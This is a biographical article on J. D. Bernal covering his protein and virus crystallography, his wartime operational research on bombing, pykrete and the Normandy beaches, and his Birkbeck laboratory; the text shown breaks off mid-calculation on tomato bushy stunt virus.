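# J. D. Bernal: His Career as Crystallographer, Wartime Scientist and Peace Campaigner

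## From Cambridge student to the first X-ray photographs of proteins, 1919–1938

John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish-born physicist who helped start the X-ray study of proteins and viruses, advised the British government during the Second World War, and later led an international peace organisation aligned with the Soviet Union. He built his scientific reputation as a crystallographer, first in London and then at Cambridge, where he and his student Dorothy Crowfoot published the first X-ray photographs of an intact protein crystal in 1934.

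### How X-ray crystallography works

X-ray crystallography is a way of finding how the atoms in a crystal are arranged from the pattern of spots made when X-rays pass through it. The unit cell is the smallest block that builds the whole crystal when repeated in three directions. Its contents usually have symmetries, which can be rotations, reflections, or either combined with a shift. Only 230 combinations of these symmetries are possible in a repeating pattern, and crystallographers call each one a space group.

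The spots appear because X-rays have wavelengths close to the distances between atoms. W. L. Bragg pictured a crystal as a stack of parallel planes of atoms, a distance d apart. A ray that reflects from the second plane travels farther than a ray that reflects from the first, and the extra distance is 2d sin θ, where θ is the angle between the ray and the planes. If that distance equals one wavelength, the two waves leave the crystal in step, reinforce each other and blacken a spot on the film. This is Bragg's law:

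wavelength = 2d sin θ

Copper gives off X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström, written Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). For planes 2 Å apart, sin θ is 1.54 divided by 4, or 0.385, and θ is about 22.6 degrees. The diffracted ray leaves at twice that angle to the original beam, so its spot falls well away from the centre of the film. For planes 60 Å apart, θ is only about 0.7 degrees, so the spot falls near the centre. Spots near the centre therefore reveal large features, such as the size and packing of whole molecules, while those farther out reveal the arrangement of atoms.

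Measuring where the spots fall gives the size of the unit cell. Locating the atoms is much harder. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the density of electrons at a point (x, y, z) in the cell is a sum of waves:

density = (1/V) Σ F cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α]

Here V is the volume of the cell, and the whole numbers h, k and l label each spot. F is the strength of the diffracted wave, which can be calculated from the blackness of the spot. The phase α is the timing of the wave. The film does not record it, and this is known as the phase problem. In the 1920s crystallographers mostly got round it by guessing a structure, calculating the spots it would give and comparing them with the photograph. This was feasible for graphite, which has four atoms in its unit cell, but not for a protein with thousands. Most of what Bernal achieved at Cambridge came from seeing how much he could learn from a crystal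 before anyone had solved the phase problem.

### Emmanuel College and the Royal Institution

Bernal entered Emmanuel College, Cambridge, in 1919 with a scholarship in mathematics. His friend, the novelist C. P. Snow, records in the biographical entry *Bernal, John Desmond* that he took a second class in the first part of the mathematics examinations, a first in chemistry, mineralogy and geology, and a second in the final physics examination. Snow had no explanation for the mathematics result, but he blamed the physics result on crystallography, which he estimated took three-quarters of Bernal's time.

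The distraction was a derivation of all 230 space groups. Mathematicians had already listed the groups in the 1890s, but Bernal wanted a new way to derive them. He used quaternions, four-part numbers invented by the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton. A quaternion can represent a rotation. One part is the cosine of half the angle, and the other three give the direction of the axis multiplied by the sine of half the angle. Multiplying two quaternions gives the single rotation that has the same effect as the two performed in turn, so algebra can replace drawings in working out which symmetries can coexist in a crystal. According to Slingsby, Barnes and colleagues (2021), in *John Desmond Bernal*, Bernal cut the typescript from 80 pages to 60 pages of dense mathematics without a diagram. It won him a share of a £30 college prize, but he did not get the first-class degree he wanted. The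 work was never published, but Snow credits it with winning him a research post under W. H. Bragg, the father of W. L. Bragg, at the Royal Institution in London.

Bernal worked there from 1923 to 1927. His first success was determining the structure of graphite in 1924. He took his photographs with a camera he had built from brass tubing, bicycle clips, an alarm clock and a bent nail, and did every calculation by hand. Graphite and diamond are both made only of carbon, but graphite is soft enough to mark paper and diamond is hard enough to cut glass. In diamond, each atom bonds strongly to four neighbours in a three-dimensional framework. Bernal found that the atoms of graphite lie in flat sheets of hexagons, with neighbours about 1.42 Å apart. The sheets are more than twice as far from one another and are held together only by weak forces, so they slide. Alternate sheets are also offset,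 so that half the atoms in one lie over the centres of the hexagons below. Physicists still call this arrangement Bernal stacking.

In 1917, Albert Hull in the United States, and Peter Debye and Paul Scherrer in Germany, proposed layered structures for graphite based on powdered samples. Bernal later worked from single crystals, which gave much better evidence for the exact arrangement. Slingsby and colleagues write that several well-known crystallographers had tried graphite and failed, and that nobody understood its softness before Bernal. The second claim goes too far, given the 1917 proposals.

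His second notable paper, in 1926, came out of impatience with the labour of identifying spots. In a rotation photograph, the crystal turns about one axis inside a cylinder of film, and the spots fall in horizontal rows. The Bernal chart is a printed grid of curves for a camera of a given radius. The user lays it over the flattened film, lines up the centres and reads off two numbers for each spot. One, written ζ (zeta), depends on the spot's height above the central row. The other, ξ (xi), completes its position in the crystallographer's map of possible reflections. These two numbers lead directly to the quantities that matter:

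- the repeat distance of the crystal along the rotation axis is nλ/ζ, where λ is the wavelength and n is the number of the row;
- the spacing d of the planes behind any spot is λ/√(ξ² + ζ²).

With copper X-rays and a camera of 30 mm radius, a crystal that repeats every 10 Å along the axis has ζ = 0.154 for its first row, which lies about 4.7 mm above the centre. The chart removed the need for trigonometry but did not help solve the phase problem.

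### Cambridge and the sterols

Bernal returned to Cambridge in 1927 as lecturer in structural crystallography. Snow passed on a story that Arthur Hutchinson, the professor of mineralogy, liked to tell about the interview. Bernal answered in monosyllables until Hutchinson asked what he would do with the department, and then talked for half an hour. Snow calls the post assistant director of research, but AIM25's archive record *Bernal, John Desmond, 1901-1971, physicist* dates that title to 1934.

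Accounts differ on when Bernal became interested in biology. Slingsby and colleagues place his interest in proteins in his London years, when he and William Astbury, another of Bragg's researchers, divided the field between them. Astbury took fibres such as hair, and Bernal took the soluble, globular proteins. Snow remembered Bernal talking about metals and new materials between 1928 and 1931, and distrusted later accounts of a lifelong quest for the origin of life. Both accounts can be right. Bernal toured European laboratories in 1928 to learn about protein research, and in 1931 he published a survey of crystals of amino acids, the units from which proteins are built. He ended the survey by asking readers to send him any crystals larger than a hundredth of a millimetre.

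Bernal's work on sterols made his reputation among chemists. Sterols are a family of compounds, including cholesterol, that share a core of linked carbon rings. Chemists had worked out the accepted arrangement of the rings by breaking the molecules apart and identifying the pieces. Heinrich Wieland and Adolf Windaus, who were mainly responsible for it, had both won Nobel Prizes. In the early 1930s the biologists Solly Zuckerman and J. B. S. Haldane steered Bernal towards crystals of the sex hormone oestrin, which he then compared with other members of the family.

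Although he could not locate any atoms in these crystals, he could still infer the shape of their molecules. The volume of the unit cell multiplied by the density of the crystal gives the mass of the cell's contents, and hence the number of molecules inside. Each molecule has to fit into its share of the space. The crystal's symmetry limits how the molecules can pack, and the way it bends light in different directions gives a clue to how they lie. The measurements suggested that molecules throughout the family were long, thin and flat, with much the same shape, and that the accepted formula made them too thick.

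Bernal's letter on vitamin D and related compounds appeared in *Nature* on 20 February 1932. His X-ray measurements ruled out the old structural formula, and later that year the London chemists Otto Rosenheim and Harold King proposed a new ring system that fitted his dimensions. After a further correction, chemists arrived at the skeleton they still use, with three six-sided rings and one five-sided ring.

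Samples now arrived at Cambridge faster than Bernal could look at them. Dorothy Crowfoot (Hodgkin after her marriage in 1937), an Oxford chemistry graduate, joined him as a doctoral student in 1932. She recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the sterol measurements had attracted her. She photographed whatever came in, measured the densities of the crystals and determined molecular weights. She had hoped to work on one compound and solve its structure, but never managed to do so in Cambridge.

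### Pepsin, 1934

Chemists had known of protein crystals since the nineteenth century, but nobody had obtained a proper pattern of spots from one. Some scientists suspected that proteins were disordered particles with no definite structure, as Caffrey explains in *J D Bernal and the genesis of structural biology*.

The crystals that settled the matter came from Uppsala in Sweden. John Philpot, an Oxford biochemist, had been growing crystals of the digestive enzyme pepsin there and left them in a refrigerator over a holiday. Hodgkin told Web of Stories that a visitor, Glenn Millikan, told Philpot he knew a man in Cambridge who would give his eyes for them. Philpot gave him a tubeful, which Millikan carried home in his shirt pocket. It turned out to be important that the crystals travelled in their mother liquor, the solution in which they had grown.

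Bernal first used his normal method. He lifted a crystal out of the tube with a needle, mounted it on a glass fibre in the open air and passed X-rays through it. Bernal and Crowfoot (1934), in *X-Ray Photographs of Crystalline Pepsin*, described the result as "nothing but a vague blackening". Under the microscope, the fresh crystals were birefringent, meaning they split light into two rays, a sign of internal order. This property quickly faded in air because the crystals were losing their structure as they dried out.

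For the next attempt, Bernal drew a crystal, still bathed in mother liquor, into a thin glass capillary and sealed it. This time spots covered the film. The published letter does not credit anyone with the idea of using the tube. Caffrey credits Bernal, but Hodgkin remembered that Bernal had borrowed the tubes from Helen Megaw, another research student, who was growing ice crystals in them. Massera and Helliwell (2023), in *Golden oldies*, accept that Megaw's work apparently inspired the method. Crystallographers went on mounting protein crystals this way for about half a century.

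Bernal and Crowfoot found a hexagonal unit cell with edges of 67 Å and 154 Å, correct to about 5 per cent. They measured only the shorter edge from the spots in the photographs. The spots along the longer edge were too close together to measure (a repeat of 154 Å would put them roughly 0.3 mm apart in a 30 mm camera), so they took the crystal's proportions under the microscope, 2.3 to 1, and multiplied the shorter edge by 2.3. They warned that the true cell might be a multiple of this one.

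A cell of that size, at the density of the crystals, weighs about 478,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom. That is almost exactly twelve times 40,000, the molecular weight of pepsin that The Svedberg had found at Uppsala with an ultracentrifuge. Bernal and Crowfoot were cautious about the match because about half the weight of the crystals was water, so the cell might contain fewer than twelve molecules.

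They drew two further conclusions from the strength of the spots. Those near the centre indicated dense, rounded molecules separated by wide, water-filled gaps. The more distant spots meant that the atoms also had the same definite arrangement inside every molecule. The second conclusion mattered more, because it meant that proteins had structures that X-rays might eventually reveal.

Their guess about what such a structure would look like was less successful. They suggested that chains of amino acids might exist only in fibrous proteins, and that the parts of a soluble protein such as pepsin might be grouped around a central core. On the same page of *Nature*, Astbury and Lomax replied from Leeds that they had photographed pepsin earlier but obtained only the blurred rings of a fibre, which they now recognised as the result of drying. They also suggested, correctly, that the molecule might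 be a chain from the start, "afterwards folded in some neat manner".

Bernal and Crowfoot could go no further because they had no way of finding the phases. Pig pepsin also turned out to be an awkward choice. *Protein crystallography and drug discovery* (Blundell, 2017) gives the long edge of its cell as about 300 Å, roughly double the 1934 figure and consistent with the letter's warning. Crystallographers did not solve the structure of pig pepsin until 1990.

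### What Dorothy Crowfoot did

Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) was away from Cambridge on the day of the first successful photograph, so Bernal made the initial discovery without her. She had pains in her joints, and her parents had arranged for her to see a doctor in London. The doctor wanted her to rest for a month, but she wrote to Bernal that she would stay with pepsin for the next few weeks and take the month in the summer. In *The beginning of my rheumatoid arthritis*, she recalled that she took the next photographs on her return. She and Bernal both signed the letter.

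In the best-known story about the experiment, Bernal spent that night wandering the streets of Cambridge, full of excitement. Hodgkin and a co-author, Riley, told the story in 1968 and wrote that the spots extended to spacings of about 2 Å, in a passage reproduced in the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire's *Introduction*. Hodgkin knew Bernal well and may have heard the story from him the same week, but she did not see it happen. The 1934 letter does not give the 2 Å figure, and the first photograph has since disappeared.

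Crowfoot returned to Oxford later in 1934 to teach and do research at Somerville College, where she acquired crystals of insulin. In 1935, with Bernal's encouragement, she published her first X-ray photographs of them under her own name. Unlike pepsin crystals, they survived in air, so she examined them dry. They contained zinc, and according to her account of their correspondence that year, quoted by Slingsby and colleagues, Bernal was already thinking of replacing it with a heavier metal and using the change in the spots to recover the phases. This is the heavy-atom method, by which others eventually solved the first protein structures. She did not solve the structure of insulin until 1969. In *Dorothy Hodgkin Memorial address*, Perutz (1995) said that she walked the streets of Oxford at night after taking her first insulin photograph, then woke in alarm at the thought that she might have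 photographed an ordinary salt. She ran a chemical test before breakfast, and it showed protein.

### Haemoglobin, and the end of Bernal's time at Cambridge

Max Perutz had come from Vienna in 1936 to study under Bernal. He wanted to work on the chemistry of life but spent his first year on mineral fragments from slag heaps. A cousin suggested he study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the physiologist Gilbert Adair gave him crystals of horse haemoglobin. Perutz took his first X-ray photographs of them late in 1937. By then Bernal had extended the laboratory's work to the structure of water and plant viruses. Isidor Fankuchen, the American physicist who worked with him on the viruses, helped Perutz interpret the results.

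The three published their results in *Nature* in March 1938. Wet crystals of haemoglobin and of the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin gave sharp reflections from spacings as small as 2 Å, little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The inference about pepsin in 1934 had rested on unspecified "distant" spots, but the 1938 paper gave a measurement, on two more proteins, that showed order almost down to single atoms. The group also noticed that the strengths of the spots changed as a crystal dried in stages. Bernal hoped that these changes might give the phases, but they did not. Perutz found a way to get the phases in 1953 by attaching heavy atoms to haemoglobin, as Bernal had envisaged for insulin.

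By 1938 Bernal was leaving Cambridge, although his standing among scientists was high. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, elected him a Fellow on 6 May 1937, when he was 35, according to its record *John Desmond Bernal*. Snow remembered conservative elders of the profession coming to Christ's College to celebrate, even though they thoroughly disapproved of Bernal's activities outside science.

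Bernal wanted an institute for research on biological molecules that would cut across the usual departments. Slingsby and colleagues write that Ernest Rutherford, the head of the Cavendish Laboratory, disliked him, that he was out of favour with the university establishment, and that he could not advance there. Colleagues tried to persuade the colleges to give him a fellowship, but none did. Snow connected this with Bernal's open communism, which he thought had done him "a little practical harm". His explanation is reasonable, and he knew the people involved, but he was writing as a friend after Bernal's death and quoted no college's reasons. It is also hard to attribute Rutherford's dislike to politics alone.

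Bernal left Cambridge to become professor of physics at Birkbeck College in London, succeeding Patrick Blackett. Snow dates the appointment to 1937, but Slingsby and colleagues date it to early 1938. Rutherford died in October 1937, and Cambridge chose a crystallographer, W. L. Bragg, to replace him. Bragg and Bernal divided the apparatus and the students between them. Fankuchen moved to London with the virus work, while Perutz stayed in Cambridge and continued working on haemoglobin.

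## War research: bomb damage, ice ships and the Normandy beaches, 1939–1945

Bernal had been at Birkbeck for less than two years when he suspended his academic work in 1939 to advise the government on air raids. Much of his war work was operational research, the use of measurement and statistics to judge and improve military or other practical operations. At first this meant counting bombs, ruined houses and casualties, and checking the totals against officials' assumptions.

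### Recruitment by Sir John Anderson

Bernal was an unlikely government adviser. He was a known communist, the security service MI5 kept a file on him, and he had been president of the Cambridge Scientists' Anti-War Group. He had also complained loudly that Britain was unprepared for attack from the air. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for civil defence, met him over lunch. According to Physics World's *J D Bernal*, Bernal was invited because he was Anderson's most outspoken critic, and Anderson saw his ability at once.

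When others questioned the choice, Anderson supposedly answered that he wanted Bernal even if the man was "as red as the flames of hell". Slingsby and colleagues give the ending as "in hell". Neither account cites a document, so the remark may have been altered in retelling, though the appointment itself is not in doubt.

Slingsby and colleagues write that Bernal's subjects in these years included gas masks, incendiary bombs on the top floors of buildings, the resistance of concrete to explosions and the design of shelters. They also write that he risked his life many times defusing unexploded bombs, but they give no place or date. The London Review of Books' *J.D. Bernal* credits him with predicting the effect of the German bombing of Coventry in 1940, but gives no figures that would allow a check.

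### Blast

Bernal studied what bombs did to buildings, and proposed that Solly Zuckerman, by then an anatomist at Oxford, should study what they did to people. According to *War on fear* (Burney, 2012), Zuckerman set out to explain why rescuers sometimes found people dead near an explosion with no wound, only bloodstained fluid at the mouth and nose. Some physiologists thought the blast wave acted through the windpipe, by suction or by pressure, while others thought it acted by striking the chest.

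Zuckerman set off graded explosions near rabbits, rats and monkeys. The animals behaved normally afterwards and he found no damage to their brains, but their lungs were bruised on the side that had faced the explosion. Suction or pressure through the windpipe would have injured both lungs, so he concluded that the blast wave had hit the chest wall and squeezed the lung behind it. This undermined the advice in an official manual of early 1940, which told people to protect their lungs by keeping their mouths open and gripping a piece of wood or rubber between their teeth.

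Bernal and Zuckerman also tested their theories on themselves by sitting in slit trenches near explosions, according to Physics World. A similar experiment later in the war nearly killed John Kendrew, a future Nobel laureate, because Bernal had misplaced a decimal point on his slide rule.

To compare one kind of shelter with another, Zuckerman's team and its statisticians used a quantity they called the vulnerable area. Suppose that p(x, y) is the probability that a bomb landing at the point (x, y) would injure a person in a given position. Adding up this probability over all the ground gives

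vulnerable area = ∫∫ p(x, y) dx dy

Multiplying the vulnerable area by the number of bombs per unit of ground gives the expected number of hits that cause injury. In an invented example, if ten bombs fall on each square kilometre and a person in the open has a vulnerable area of 1,000 square metres, the risk of injury is about 1 in 100. A shelter that reduces the area to 100 square metres reduces the risk to 1 in 1,000.

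### The Birmingham and Hull survey

In August 1941 Zuckerman turned from studying individual casualties to studying whole towns. He wanted to know how people behaved in raids, partly to guide shelter policy. Lord Cherwell (the physicist Frederick Lindemann), Churchill's chief scientific adviser, wanted a firmer basis for deciding how to bomb Germany. Zuckerman later traced the survey to a conversation with Cherwell late that month, but Burney found a memorandum, which Zuckerman himself had dated to about 12 August, proposing a psychological survey. The survey probably combined the two men's interests.

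Zuckerman chose Birmingham and Hull because the government's Bomb Census had recorded almost every bomb that fell on them, and because they were a typical manufacturing town and a typical port. The Zuckerman Archive's *Social and economic study of the effects of air raids on towns* (1941), a plan dated 29 September, proposed studying transport in Hull and industrial plants in Birmingham. Researchers were to collect economic data and record the character of each raid. They were also to record the state of food supplies, rest centres and morale immediately afterwards, and then repairs, evacuation and the longer recovery.

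In Hull, where raids had damaged about half the housing, the team interviewed some 900 randomly chosen dock workers between November 1941 and January 1942. Russell Fraser, the psychiatrist on the survey, asked about bodily symptoms and changes in sleep, drinking and smoking, but avoided asking people how frightened they had been. Since the raids came at night, he treated abnormal anxiety during the day as a sign of neurosis. Burney describes the work as rushed and the criteria as crude. The team also collected hundreds of essays by schoolchildren and designed a form of about 50 columns for coding them, but left most of the essays unread.

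The raids had killed about 2,000 people in Birmingham, or 0.2 per cent of its population, and seriously damaged 18,000 houses, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids on Birmingham* (1942). The note reported little interference with work or morale. The final report found "no evidence of breakdown of morale" in Birmingham or Hull, no panic and no measurable effect on health. Zuckerman and Bernal called the nightly exodus from Hull, known as trekking, a considered response to the situation, whereas newspapers and officials had treated it as a sign of failing morale.

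They ended by estimating that it would probably take raids about five times heavier than any Britain had experienced to completely break down a town's life and work. Burney found the same sentence in earlier drafts with a blank in place of the number. Neither city had come close to breaking down, so the figure was little more than a guess.

### What Cherwell made of it

On 30 March 1942, Cherwell sent Churchill his memorandum urging the bombing of German housing, without waiting for the final report on the effects of air raids. The first draft of Zuckerman and Bernal's *A quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942) is dated 13 March, and the second 2 April. The Ministry of Home Security's final version, the Zuckerman Archive's *Quantitative study of the total effect of air raids* (1942), followed on 8 April.

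His case rested on a calculation. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere had shown that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber was expected to fly about 14 missions in its life, carrying 3 tons each time, so it would drop about 40 tons and make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to produce 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit built-up areas, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Germany's 58 largest towns had 22 million inhabitants.

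Cherwell wrote that morale in Hull showed signs of strain, although bombs had demolished only a tenth of its houses, and that there seemed little doubt that ten times the damage would "break the spirit of the people".

The survey gave Cherwell evidence on damage to houses, but it did not support this conclusion about morale. Zuckerman and Bernal had found alarm and anxiety in Hull, so his mention of strain was not false, but they had not found that strain grew into collapse as the bombing grew heavier. Their estimate of five times came closest to such a claim, and the drafts still had a blank for that figure when Cherwell wrote.

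Critics at the time attacked his arithmetic instead. Sir Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, expected 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000 and doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. Those two corrections alone cut the 200,000 tons to 70,000. Even so, the memorandum helped the Air Ministry defend area bombing, which it had already adopted in a directive of 14 February. Historians still disagree about whether the memorandum was decisive.

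The argument reopened in 1961, the year C. P. Snow published *Science and Government*, his account of the quarrel between Tizard and Cherwell. In *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times'*, Bernal (1961) wrote that Cherwell had seen how little the raids affected Birmingham and had concluded that German cities needed much heavier bombing. He did not accuse Cherwell of inventing a collapse in morale, but he compared Cherwell's reasoning unfavourably with Tizard's careful logic.

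Zuckerman thought the draft unfair. In *Letter, SZ to J.D. Bernal, 30/4/61* (1961), he reminded Bernal that Zuckerman himself had suggested the survey to Cherwell because of the poor results of British bombing, and that Bernal had agreed on its value. The next day, in *Letter, SZ to J.D. Bernal, 1/5/61*, he sent Bernal a passage in which Tizard denied any fundamental disagreement with the bombing policy. Tizard had doubted only that bombing would be decisive without a much larger force, of about 4,000 aircraft.

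Zuckerman later wrote in his autobiography that Cherwell's conclusion was "the very reverse of what we had stated". Bernal's milder version fits the documents better, because he and Zuckerman had ended their report by estimating how much more bombing it would take to break a town.

### Combined Operations and the ice ship

In the spring of 1942 Bernal became an adviser to Lord Louis Mountbatten's Combined Operations, the British command for joint sea, land and air attacks. Slingsby and colleagues write that Mountbatten invited him in April. Mountbatten (1942), in *Letter, Louis Mountbatten to SZ, 3/5/42*, credited Tizard with arranging the post of Scientific Liaison Officer and invited Zuckerman to join Bernal in it.

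Bernal also worked there on Habakkuk, a plan for a floating airfield made of ice. Geoffrey Pyke, an inventor on Mountbatten's staff, wanted to give aircraft a base in mid-ocean that would cost little in materials. Each vessel was to be as big as 25 ordinary aircraft carriers, with its own propulsion, a gigantic rudder and refrigeration inside the hull.

Plain ice was too brittle because a crack runs straight through it. The designers chose pykrete, a frozen mixture of about 85 per cent ice and 15 per cent wood shavings or pulp. The wood fibres lie across the path of a crack and hold the ice together. Slingsby and colleagues report that well-made pykrete is stronger than concrete, weight for weight, and conducts heat about a tenth as well as ice. That reduction looks too large for a material that is mostly ice. Pykrete's slow melting is probably due more to the fibres left on the surface as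 the outer ice melts, which shield the ice beneath.

Bernal recruited Max Perutz to test the material in a laboratory under Smithfield Market in London. The government had interned Perutz as an enemy alien in 1940 and shipped him to Canada. He had returned to his haemoglobin crystals in Cambridge at the start of 1941. He had to travel to the United States for Habakkuk demonstrations, so in 1943 officials pressed the Home Office to naturalise him, and he received a British passport.

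Senior officers saw a cruder test. The American General Arnold took an axe to a block of ice and broke it easily, then struck a block of pykrete and gasped in pain as the shock ran up his arm. Mountbatten fired a revolver at both. The ice shattered, but the bullet bounced off the pykrete and narrowly missed an officer. The story is uncertain. Slingsby and colleagues place this demonstration aboard the liner *Queen Mary* and say only that they "believe" Churchill was there.

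Habakkuk failed because the planners kept asking more of it. They raised the required range to 7,000 miles and the working life to between three and five years, and they wanted it to carry bombers as well as fighters. Meanwhile aircraft were flying farther without refuelling, which reduced the need for a base in mid-ocean, and the planners cancelled the project.

### Reading the Normandy beaches

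Bernal's work on the Normandy landings proved more useful. The planners needed to know whether the beaches would bear tanks and lorries, how steeply they sloped, and where vehicles could get off them. As late as September 1943 they had no specific, current information and could not gather it openly without revealing where the attack would come.

According to Crystal Edges' *D-Day and Crystallography*, which relies on Andrew Brown's 2005 biography of Bernal, he first saw the charts in Washington at the end of August. They reminded him of a holiday at Arromanches ten years earlier, when the sea had been cloudy with peat. A layer of soft peat under the sand could trap a tank.

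Bernal looked for evidence in sources that naval intelligence had ignored. He started with the *Guide Bleu*, a tourist guidebook, then went to the British Museum and the Oxford library for the proceedings of the Linnean Society of Caen. He read every volume from 1840 onwards, paying special attention to the summer excursions of local naturalists. One contributor, the Abbé Hue, was a priest with a passion for the bay's geology. Bernal also used a twelfth-century Norman epic and old place names. The name Hable de Heurtot, for example, suggested that a low promontory had once had a harbour. He came to picture the area as a former wooded valley between rocky edges, which would account for the peat.

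Air photographs could supply the beach slopes that the books lacked. If a pilot photographs a beach at two known heights of the tide, the two waterlines act as contours. If the sea has dropped 3 metres and the waterline has moved 300 metres, the slope is 1 in 100. But a photograph cannot show whether clay or peat lies under the sand, so someone had to collect samples.

In a despatch printed in the London Gazette (1947), the invasion's naval commander wrote that a geological estimate, whose author he did not name, had "reported unfavourably" on the beaches. Reconnaissance parties from Combined Operations therefore examined the beaches between November 1943 and January 1944, on the darkest nights of each month. Motor launches towed their small survey craft towards France, and later parties used midget submarines. Decoy operations elsewhere along the coast hid the real area of interest. Major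 Logan Scott-Bowden and Sergeant Bruce Ogden-Smith were among the men who brought back samples. By the end of January Bernal had submitted his final reports on the chosen beaches, including routes on and off them for heavy vehicles.

He then went to see whether he had been right. Crystal Edges puts his arrival on 7 June 1944, the day after the landing, and says he stayed an extra day. Zuckerman (1972), in *Letter, SZ to Earl Mountbatten, 22/4/72*, put the expedition three days after D-Day. The earlier date is more likely, because Bernal's own account, described in AIM25's *BERNAL, Professor John Desmond (1901-1971)*, covers 5 to 8 June. In the marshes near Courseulles he found tanks stuck in ditches, as he had expected. He wrote that the obstacles on the beaches matched the charts in almost every detail. He was judging his own work, but his prediction about the ditches was at least specific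 enough to check.

The trip annoyed General Frederick Morgan, one of the invasion's planners. According to Zuckerman, Morgan suggested that Bernal set up a "Command of Scientists" to help the Americans fight their way to Cherbourg.

After D-Day Bernal went to Ceylon, where he tested bombs for use in the jungle and talked to Kendrew about proteins. The United States awarded him its Medal of Freedom in 1945. His last official task, in 1945–46, was to help calculate what it would take to knock out the major powers in a nuclear war.

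### Mulberry and the argument over credit

Some admirers have credited Bernal with designing the Mulberry harbours, the artificial ports that the Allies towed to Normandy in sections, but others have a stronger claim. The naval commander's despatch names Commodore John Hughes-Hallett as the man believed to have first suggested artificial harbours for the assault area, using sunken ships, and credits the War Office with the original designs for concrete caissons. McMaster University's *The difficulties will argue for themselves* traces the basic idea to a plan of Churchill's from the First World War. It adds that the War Office set up a department in 1941 to assess designs, including one by the Welsh civil engineer Hugh Iorys Hughes. It describes Bernal as one member of a large team.

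He seems to have advised and persuaded. Slingsby and colleagues include breakwaters among his wartime subjects. Physics World repeats the science writer Ritchie Calder's story that Bernal won Churchill over to the harbours by floating paper boats in a bathtub on the *Queen Mary*. Even if the story is true, it is about promoting the harbours rather than designing them.

According to the naval commander's despatch, specialist teams called the Combined Operations Pilotage Parties carried out the reconnaissance of the beaches before the landing. Crystal Edges describes Bernal guiding the work while Scott-Bowden and Ogden-Smith collected samples. Another story, that Bernal secretly inspected the beaches himself before the landing, may have grown out of two trips he did make to Normandy, one on holiday before the war and one just after D-Day.

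Zuckerman went further, arguing that Bernal had contributed little to the invasion beyond a "general catalytic influence" (quoted in Faulks, *A flawed genius*, 2005). He pursued the matter for years, and the Zuckerman Archive's *CSA. Correspondence with and concerning J.D. Bernal* describes efforts by him and others to prove that some of Bernal's claims about his war work were false.

Brown answered him in the biography. Faulks writes that Brown found witnesses who thought Bernal's contribution highly significant. In *Ubiquitous thinker with a soft spot for Stalinism*, Turney (2006) judged that Brown had convincingly shown that Bernal did not exaggerate his role.

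The dates also count against Zuckerman. He was advising the Allied air command in the Mediterranean by early 1943 and returned to Britain only in January 1944, so he was abroad for most of the months in which Bernal worked on the beaches. His letters from the time suggest that he thought more highly of Bernal then. On 3 February 1944, he still expected that the two of them could direct the planning of a project together (*Letter, SZ to Earl Mountbatten, 3/2/44*).

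## The Birkbeck laboratory: viruses, liquids and the people he recruited

Birkbeck College appointed Bernal professor of physics in 1937, and he took up the chair early in 1938. The college, which had begun as the London Mechanics' Institution, taught in the evenings so that people with jobs could study for degrees. Slingsby and colleagues remark that this suited Bernal's politics better than Cambridge had.

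In January 1939 Bernal lectured on proteins at the Royal Institution and argued that only a physical trick, such as the heavy-atom method, would solve the phase problem. He also suggested that a protein molecule holds together because some of its side groups are oily. These groups attract one another only weakly, but water drives them together. The protein chemist Charles Tanford later judged that most of the field took another twenty years to understand much of what Bernal had seen.

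As war approached, Bernal sent his students and equipment to Hodgkin in Oxford and sent Fankuchen to the United States with most of his materials. Incendiary bombs hit the college in the early hours of 25 September 1940.

### Two damaged houses in Torrington Square

Bernal returned to Birkbeck in 1946, according to the college's *History* (2003). His group worked in temporary rooms until W. L. Bragg opened the Biomolecular Research Laboratory at 21–22 Torrington Square on 1 July 1948. The laboratory occupied two bomb-damaged Georgian houses, only partly repaired, which Bernal (1962) called "some ruined houses" in *Crystallography in Britain during and after World War II*. The college meant the arrangement to be temporary, but it lasted almost twenty years. Bernal lived in a flat on the top floor, where he could easily check on the students below.

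A grant from the Nuffield Foundation paid for the work on proteins and viruses. *Crystallography at Birkbeck* (Palmer, 2023) describes the original groups. Harry Carlisle led the work on proteins and viruses, Werner Ehrenberg designed X-ray tubes, and Andrew Booth developed computing. Helen Megaw started research on cement, which Jim Jeffery took over when she left in 1946. Britain was rebuilding, and the construction industry wanted to know why cement sets and shrinks. Bernal also thought the same long-range forces acted in wet cement and in biological gels.

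From 1949 the laboratory ran postgraduate classes in crystallography. Part-time students on the master's course attended lectures from six to nine, five evenings a week, for two years, and did their practical work on Saturdays.

Protein research was slow and the laboratory had little money. Carlisle chose ribonuclease, an enzyme small enough to offer some hope of success. He estimated the strength of many thousands of diffraction spots by eye, and Palmer writes that this damaged his sight. In 1950 the American crystallographer David Harker accepted a million dollars to solve a protein structure and chose the same enzyme. Harker's team published its structure in 1967, and Birkbeck published its own in 1974.

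### Plant viruses before the war

The laboratory's greatest success was with viruses, a subject Bernal had pioneered in Cambridge. Fankuchen arrived in Cambridge in 1935 to study sterols, but Bernal put him to work on tobacco mosaic virus (TMV), which N. W. Pirie had purified from the sap of infected tobacco plants.

Bernal and Fankuchen photographed the virus in solution and in wet and dry gels. They found that it consisted of long rods and formed a liquid crystal, in which the rods line up side by side without the full order of a solid crystal. As a gel dries, the rods move closer together, which changes any part of the pattern that comes from their packing, but most of the pattern came from inside the rods. This part suggested piles of smaller units, each about 22 by 20 by 20 Å, though they could not work out how the units fitted together. They published their results in 1941.

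They also studied tomato bushy stunt virus, whose particles are round. Their first photograph came from a powder of tiny wet crystals and showed only two lines. Hodgkin described Bernal excitedly measuring them on the wet film with a ruler and dividers. He assumed that the unit cell was body-centred cubic, a cube with a particle at each corner and another in the middle, and calculated an edge of 390 Å.

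Eight cells share each corner particle, so one cell contains 8 × ⅛ + 1 = 2 particles. The diagonal through the cube is √3 times the edge, and the middle particle lies halfway along it. The distance between neighbouring centres is therefore

(√3/2) × 390 Å ≈ 338 Å

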